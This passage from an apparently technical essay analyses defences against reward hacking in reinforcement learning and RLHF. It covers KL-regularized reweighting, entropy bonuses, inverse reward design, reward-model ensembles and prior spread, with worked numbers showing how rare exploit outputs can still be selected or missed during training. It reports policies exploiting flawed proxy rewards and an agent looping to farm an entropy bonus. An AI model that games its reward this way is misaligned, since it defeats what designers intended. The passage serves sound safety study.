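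*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) considers forward KL for a different purpose, as the ideal measure of how far the trained model is from a target distribution based on reward. Computing it is intractable, so the method instead minimizes the mean squared error between the model and a target over a small group of sampled outputs. This may help a model keep several good answers, but a model that matched the target perfectly would still give a flawed output in the group the probability that the target assigns to it.

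To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to every high-scoring region. This improved variety and performance in their experiments with language and chemical models. However, it could remove the prior's protection when high scores are wrong. If ten correct answers and ten rare exploits all get the same high score, reweighting the original model keeps the exploits rare, but spreading the probability evenly gives them half the probability.

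### Entropy as protection against changes

In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning protects against some changes in the reward and the environment. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push an object and then faced a new obstacle. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often went around the obstacle, while the deterministic policy almost always hit it.

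For rewards, the idea is that an opponent may lower the reward after seeing the policy, but only within a budget. The same argument works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. At a temperature of 1, let c be the largest value the opponent may give to log E_π₀[exp(proxy − true reward)]. Then:

worst true reward = E_π[proxy] − KL(π ‖ π₀) − c

Maximizing the penalized proxy therefore maximizes the worst-case true reward. But covering a large, rare error requires a large budget c. Suppose the flawed output, which scores 20, is really worth 0, while ordinary outputs are worth 5. Then c has to be 8.49 to cover this error. The best penalized value is 8.52, so the guaranteed true reward is only 0.03. The reweighted policy actually earns about 0.15, while the reference policy earns almost 5.

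Eysenbach and Levine's result for changed environments requires a modified reward and covers only changes within a limit that depends on the policy. An agent can also exploit the entropy bonus itself, as in Tolpin's example of an agent that loops to collect more of it.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Another defence treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design:

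P(goal | proxy) ∝ P(goal) × P(proxy | goal, training environment)

The likelihood is higher for proxies that would lead to behavior that serves the goal in the environment the designer had in mind. In the main example, a designer writes rewards for grass and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava. The proxy fits the training environment whether lava is harmless or dangerous, so it provides no evidence about lava. A cautious planner that considers both possibilities avoids the lava.

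Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points and the robot's prior gives a 5% chance that lava loses 100 points. The expected loss is 5, so the robot goes around. At 1%, the expected loss is 1, and a planner that maximizes expected reward crosses, while one that plans for the worst case still goes around. If the prior gives no probability to dangerous lava, both planners cross. The same happens if the robot's list of features doesn't distinguish lava from dirt. Uncertainty over rewards only helps when the prior includes something close to the true goal.

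A program also has to combine the possible rewards correctly. Suppose five reward functions are equally likely. Four give the flawed output the ordinary score of 5, and one gives it 20. With a reference probability of one in 100,000 and a temperature of 1:

| How the program combines the rewards | Probability of the flawed output |
|---|---|
| Draw one reward function inside the program and condition on optimality | 87% |
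| Average the five scores, then reweight | 0.02% |
| Use the lowest score, then reweight | 0.001% |

The first program selects for reward functions that give its own output a high score, just as exact conditioning selects for lucky events. This optimism is useful in K-learning, where the agent will observe the reward and correct its beliefs. When the true reward remains hidden, an inner inference should average over the reward functions before the outer inference applies the weight.

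Later work approximates uncertainty with several reward models. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using ensembles, and optimized conservatively where the models disagreed. This almost eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n, and worked with PPO when they added a small KL penalty. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because models with similar training share some errors, and a wrong score looks certain when the models agree on it.

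### Errors in the prior and in the inference

All of these defences except inverse reward design depend on a reference policy. If that policy already produces exploits 1% of the time, the top 1% of its outputs may consist entirely of exploits, and the limit of 1/P(E) does not rule this out.

The spread of the prior matters too. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a model whose outputs form bell-shaped clusters, with a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target. Reweighting moves the centre of a cluster with standard deviation σ this fraction of the way to the target:

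2σ² / (2σ² + α)

At a temperature of 1, a cluster with a standard deviation of 1 moves 67% of the way to the target, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves only 2%. A broad prior therefore does little to prevent movement toward a wrong target, but a narrow one can prevent useful learning.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested the second problem with a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance, varying only the spread of its actions. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalties and training updates became extremely large, and training became unstable or performance fell.

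Approximate inference can hide exploitation, just as a sampler can miss the best plan. A training run that generates 10,000 outputs from a policy close to the reference will probably never produce the flawed output, so the model looks safe even though the target distribution gives that output a probability of 97%. In a longer run with the same reward and temperature, the model may find that output and then quickly learn to produce it.
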